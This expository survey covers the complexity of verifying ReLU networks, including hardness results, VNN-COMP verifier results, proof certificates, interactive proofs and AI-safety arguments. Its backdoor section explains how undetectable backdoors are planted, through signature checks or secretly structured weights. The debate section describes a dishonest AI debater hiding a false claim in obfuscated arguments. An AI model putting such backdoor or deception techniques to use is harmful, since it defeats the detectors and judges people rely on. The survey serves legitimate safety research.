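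The CNF network looks fragile under such noise. Its largest output can be only 1 higher when the formula is satisfiable than when it is unsatisfiable. Noise changes a number of weights proportional to the number of clauses $m$, and for large formulas the combined effect of these changes can exceed that gap.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* avoids the problem by starting from formulas with a larger gap. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-CNF formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian's network has one hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause. On 0/1 inputs, a satisfied clause adds 1/3 to the output and a false one adds 0, and rounding a fractional input never lowers the total. For a formula with $m$ clauses, the largest output is therefore $m/3$ if the formula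 is satisfiable and at most $m/3-m/30$ if every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. A safety threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of $m/60$ on each side.

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, on coefficients between −1 and 1. Soltanalian bounds how much each coefficient can affect the output and adds up the bounds. The total shift is at most about $0.009m$ on average, roughly half the margin. Because this bound and the margin both grow in proportion to $m$, the same noise level works for formulas of every size, and the probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$.

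Suppose an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on such noisy networks. One could then decide whether a formula is satisfiable by building its network, adding the noise, and running the verifier with a time limit. This would solve an NP-hard problem in randomised polynomial time, so the theorem assumes that no algorithm can do so, written NP ⊄ BPP. Most theorists believe that randomness does not let polynomial-time algorithms solve more problems. If so, the assumption is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

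A numerical test in the same report shows why the size of the gap matters. It measured the noise level at which a simple bound still guaranteed the right answer half the time. As the network grew from one block of clauses to 128, this level stayed near 0.0011 when the gap grew with the network, but fell to 0.0000085 when the gap was constant.

The theorem shows that some hard networks do not depend on exact coincidences between weights. But each noisy network still starts from an encoded formula, whose structure survives in the connections and the signs of the weights. Soltanalian makes no claim about networks trained on data.

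### Backdoors that no efficient detector finds

Cryptography produces hard instances that look like honestly trained networks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir describe two constructions.

The first adds a digital signature check to any classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check one. The attacker changes an input slightly so that part of it becomes a valid signature of the rest, and the network then outputs the class the attacker wants. A user who can only run the network cannot find any input on which it differs from the clean version, because that would mean forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

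The second construction is hidden even from a detector that has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random, where training changes only the output weights. The attacker draws the hidden weights from a distribution that looks normal but has structure along one secret direction. In the version with cosine nodes, shifting an input along this direction reverses its class. Under an assumption from lattice cryptography, no efficient detector can distinguish these networks from honestly trained ones. A version for ReLU nodes depends on a different assumption.

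These results differ from the $\Sigma_2^p$-completeness of trigger detection, and Wurm notes that neither implies the other:

| | Trigger detection | Undetectable backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Hard instances | at least some | nearly all that the attacker produces |
| Assumption | the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | particular cryptographic problems are hard |
| Excluded | exact detection with polynomially many robustness queries | any efficient detection, even with occasional errors |

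The cryptographic results need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which concerns only the worst case. The two definitions of a backdoor also differ. In the signature construction, the change that activates the backdoor depends on the rest of the input, so no fixed patch would work on every image. An exact trigger detector could therefore correctly report that a backdoored network has no trigger.

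The second construction also implies a limit on incomplete verifiers. Suppose a fast certifier never falsely claims that a network is robust. Then it cannot certify a backdoored network against perturbations as large as the secret shift. If it certified a noticeable share of honest networks of the same type, its output would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the assumption rules out. It must therefore return "unknown" for almost all honest networks, including any that are robust. Worst-case hardness alone would allow a fast certifier that succeeds on all the robust ones.

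Some defences are still possible. The attacker has to control the training or its random numbers, so a buyer who supplies the random numbers and can check the training run blocks the second construction. Defenders can also try to recognise a trigger when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study such defences against attackers whose method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. They prove that an efficient defence exists for every efficiently learnable class of functions and for polynomial-size decision trees. Under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for general polynomial-size circuits.

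### Networks with few inputs

The reductions from 3-SAT use one input per variable, but many controllers have only a few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have five. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, prove that verifying networks with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in the number of nodes when everything else in the problem, including the number of inputs, is fixed.

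Each hidden node switches between active and inactive across a hyperplane. In $d$ dimensions, $n$ hyperplanes create at most $\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom nk$ regions, and a few linear programs solve the verification problem on each region. For 300 nodes and five inputs, there are at most about 20 billion regions, compared with $2^{300}$ conceivable activation patterns. With 300 or more inputs, the bound is also $2^{300}$, so it no longer reduces the number of cases to check.

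Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar theorem for two-level lattice networks, which compute the largest of several minima of linear functions. The boundaries between a network's linear regions lie where two of these functions are equal, so $N$ functions give at most $N(N-1)/2$ boundary hyperplanes. A designer could choose this form to make verification easier, but the network may become much larger. Some deep networks compute exponentially many different linear functions across their regions, and an equivalent lattice network would need to contain them all.

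An ordinary network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ nodes has at most on the order of $n^{hd}$ regions. An algorithm that lists them runs in polynomial time for each fixed $h$ and $d$, but the exponent grows with both. A better algorithm would confine the dependence on $d$ to a separate factor, as in $2^dn^2$, and problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. With 1,000 nodes and 10 inputs, $2^dn^2$ is about a billion, while $n^d$ is $10^{30}$.

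Froese and colleagues show that, under the exponential time hypothesis, verifying a network with $n$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs takes time in which the exponent of $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, even with one hidden layer. Listing the regions is therefore close to optimal. Limiting the number of inputs does not make verification tractable if the depth can grow, since deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input.

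Some other properties become easier to decide when the input dimension $d$ is small. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether one ReLU layer maps different inputs to different outputs is coNP-complete. Their algorithm runs in time $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial, and for $d = 5$ the first factor is only 7,776.

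None of these algorithms helps with image classifiers. Robustness concerns every small change to an image, and these changes fill a region of full dimension even if the images themselves lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

### What current verifiers solve

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for some of the tools:

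| Tool | Solved | Safety proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The competition's winner solved 94 percent of the instances, although the general problem is coNP-complete. SuperSimple only runs an attack and then computes bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. It still solved 46 percent, so many of the instances can be solved without an exponential search.

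The total is weak evidence about large networks. Of the 3,373 instances, 1,080 come from one benchmark, whose sentence-classifying networks have about 4,000 parameters. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and is used in 18 instances, some of which change only a single pixel. It is about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and GPT-3, from 2020, is more than a thousand times larger.

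The choice of instances also affects the result. Tool developers vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, but the proposers of several image benchmarks removed cases that a basic bound could prove. The competition also includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Even these are not necessarily difficult, since modern SAT solvers decide random formulas of that size in well under a second.

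Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. For one benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that rewards provable robustness, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5 percent of the 60,000 runs timed out. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the networks classified about 57 percent of the images correctly and were provably robust on about 35 percent, whereas ordinary classifiers exceed 95 percent accuracy. With changes of up to 2/255, a wider network was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than a narrower one but had more than twice as many timeouts.

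The difficulty of verifying a network depends on both the function it computes and how it computes it. The tool Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its function, by replacing nodes that are always active or always inactive on the input region with nodes that switch. A developer who wants a network to be easier to verify can aim for more nodes that don't switch on that region.

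A verifier can run out of memory before its exponential search begins. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations need all of a network's weights and relaxation coefficients on one graphics card. They split the weights across two cards, which reduced peak memory use by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks without changing the bounds. When the verifier also splits the problem into cases, the adjustable slopes of its linear bounds take up most of the memory, and their method does not divide these slopes between cards.

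The competition's success is also limited to problems at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. Its new specification format can describe several networks or several runs, as in equivalence and monotonicity, but the task is still to decide whether some set of inputs violates the specification. The competition provides no evidence about exact trigger detection, repair or counting.

### Counterexamples and proofs from an untrusted prover

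If a developer claims that a network is safe, a regulator may not trust the developer's verifier. The table shows what evidence the developer could supply instead:

| Claim | Evidence | How much the regulator has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Some input is unsafe | The input | One run of the network |
| No input is unsafe | A proof that covers every case | Possibly exponentially many cases |
| Exactly $k$ inputs are unsafe | Answers to random questions | Polynomially many messages |

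VNN-COMP treats the first two claims differently for this reason. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input, and the organisers run the network on it. The same network can give slightly different outputs in different software, so in 2026 the organisers specified the software version for this check. Counterexamples that met the output constraints only to within 0.0001 earned points but did not count as refuting another tool's claim of safety.

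To prove safety, a verifier must show that the linear program is infeasible for every activation pattern it could not rule out in some other way. Each infeasible program has a short Farkas certificate, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. In one case of the earlier example with $\max(x_1,x_2)$, adding $x_1\le1$ and $-x_1\le-2$ gives $0\le-1$. A small program can check these certificates, so users don't have to trust the verifier that found them.

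Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added this kind of proof production to a verifier in 2022. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs of safety is a long-term aim of the competition. Such proofs would be useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second and was written in two months by developers using an AI coding assistant. With a proof checker, it would not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

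The number of cases remains the obstacle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) addresses the size of such proofs, but no general method can always make them short unless NP = coNP. For some restricted kinds of proof, exponential lower bounds on length are known without any assumption. For example, Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a basic proof method for Boolean formulas, needs exponentially long proofs for certain simple formulas.

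### Interactive proofs

A checker who may ask random questions can verify far more than one who only reads a proof. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed this for counts in 1990 with the sumcheck protocol. The formula "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $b$)", which has two satisfying assignments, illustrates it. First, we turn the formula into a polynomial that is 1 at satisfying assignments and 0 at the others:

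$$g(a,b)=\big(1-(1-a)(1-b)\big)\big(1-a(1-b)\big).$$

The protocol also uses the polynomial's values at numbers other than 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101.

1. The prover claims that the count is 2 and sends $q_1(X)=g(X,0)+g(X,1)=1+X-X^2$. The checker confirms that $q_1(0)+q_1(1)=2$.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 3, and computes $q_1(3)=-5$. The prover now has to show that $g(3,0)+g(3,1)=-5$.
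3. The prover sends $q_2(Y)=g(3,Y)=-6Y^2+13Y-6$. The checker confirms that $q_2(0)+q_2(1)=-5$.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 5, and calculates $g(3,5)$ directly from the formula. The result, −91, matches $q_2(5)$.

If the true count is 2 but the prover claims 3, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in the first step. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two of the 101 numbers, so the checker's random choice almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim, which the checker detects in the last step. The chance that a false claim survives both rounds is at most 4/101, and a larger prime makes it negligible.

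To apply this to a network with 0/1 inputs, one translates the computation into a formula with extra variables for the intermediate bits. Each input determines these bits, so the formula has as many satisfying assignments as the network has violating inputs. The network is safe exactly when this number is zero. Safety therefore has an interactive proof with polynomially many short messages, even if every written proof is exponentially long.

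In 1990, Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, so it covers trigger detection and the bit-vector specifications for rounded arithmetic. It also covers weight faults, because $\exists\mathbb R$ lies in PSPACE.

The protocol makes the answer easier to check, but not easier to find. In the basic version, the prover adds up $g$ over all assignments, so a network with 30 binary inputs requires about a billion evaluations, and one with 300 is infeasible. Practical systems use sumcheck to confirm individual outputs rather than a property of all outputs. SafetyNets (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017), for example, lets a user check that a cloud provider ran a network correctly on given inputs.

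### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center has proposed a kind of evidence weaker than proof. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture, published in 2025, is motivated by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which transform strings of $3n$ bits without losing information. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and a random circuit maps each one to an output that also ends in $n$ zeros with probability about $2^{-n}$. On average, then, about $2^n$ inputs end in $n$ zeros and have outputs that do too. For $n=10$, that is about 1,000 inputs, and the probability that a random circuit has none is roughly $10^{-445}$. A circuit with no such input presumably has some special structure.

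According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one polynomial-length explanation for each circuit that has no such input, but accepts no explanation for 99 percent of random circuits.

The second condition is deliberately weak. If the checker never accepted a false claim, the explanations would be ordinary certificates, and a coNP property would be in NP. The conjecture avoids this by letting the checker accept some circuits that lack the property. An untrusted developer could then design a circuit that lacks the property but still passes, so the explanations would not be proofs of safety even if the conjecture is true.

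The Alignment Research Center is interested in such explanations partly because they might help detect unusual behaviour. If a trained network's good behaviour has a short explanation, a developer might be able to detect inputs on which the network behaves well for a different reason. Nobody has proved the conjecture for random circuits, and extending it to trained networks would be a further step.

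### Arguments about advanced AI

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that perfect containment of a superintelligent system is impossible. They consider a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. The program causes harm if and only if the computation halts, so an algorithm that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

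Like the NP-hardness of verification, this argument concerns a method that must handle every program. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2025) accept the undecidability but argue that developers don't have to judge arbitrary programs. They can instead build systems from components with proven properties and require every run to stop. A containment system can also refuse to run any program that it cannot prove safe. It will then reject some harmless programs, so its practical value depends on whether it still accepts useful ones.

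The argument also does not apply to a single pass through a network, since verifying one pass against a linear specification is decidable. It applies more directly to an agent that runs a network repeatedly, although the problem is still decidable in principle if the agent's memory is finite.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) draws an optimistic conclusion from the difference between finding a proof and checking one. It proposes that powerful AI systems write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. A small, trusted checker would accept only programs with valid proofs, however capable or deceptive the system that wrote them. Since the AI can choose the program, the plan can work even if some networks have no short proofs, as long as some program that does the task has one.

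The usual objection concerns the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that proofs apply to models of the world, and that nobody has models of biology or human society accurate enough to prove the absence of serious harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues explicitly include a world model in their proposal, alongside the specification and the verifier, and suggest ways to build and test one. Complexity theory does not settle this disagreement, because its results assume a network and a precisely stated property, and Dickson doubts that anyone can state the property.

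A third line of argument uses interaction. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In their complexity analogy, a polynomial-time judge can check only NP claims with one adviser's help, but can decide every PSPACE problem by watching two optimal debaters. In trigger detection, for example, one debater names a trigger, the other names an image on which it fails, and the judge runs the network once to check.

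The judge reaches the right answer only if both debaters play well. If the trigger fails on a single image and the second debater cannot find it, the first debater wins with a false claim. Finding such an image is NP-hard. Barnes and Christiano described a related problem, obfuscated arguments, in 2020. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible steps, and the honest debater knows that some step is wrong but can't find it.

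*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with exponentially more. The guarantee covers questions that a polynomial-time computation can answer, even if it consults human judgement, and claims with certificates of polynomial length. The exact safety of an arbitrary network is not known to fall into either category.
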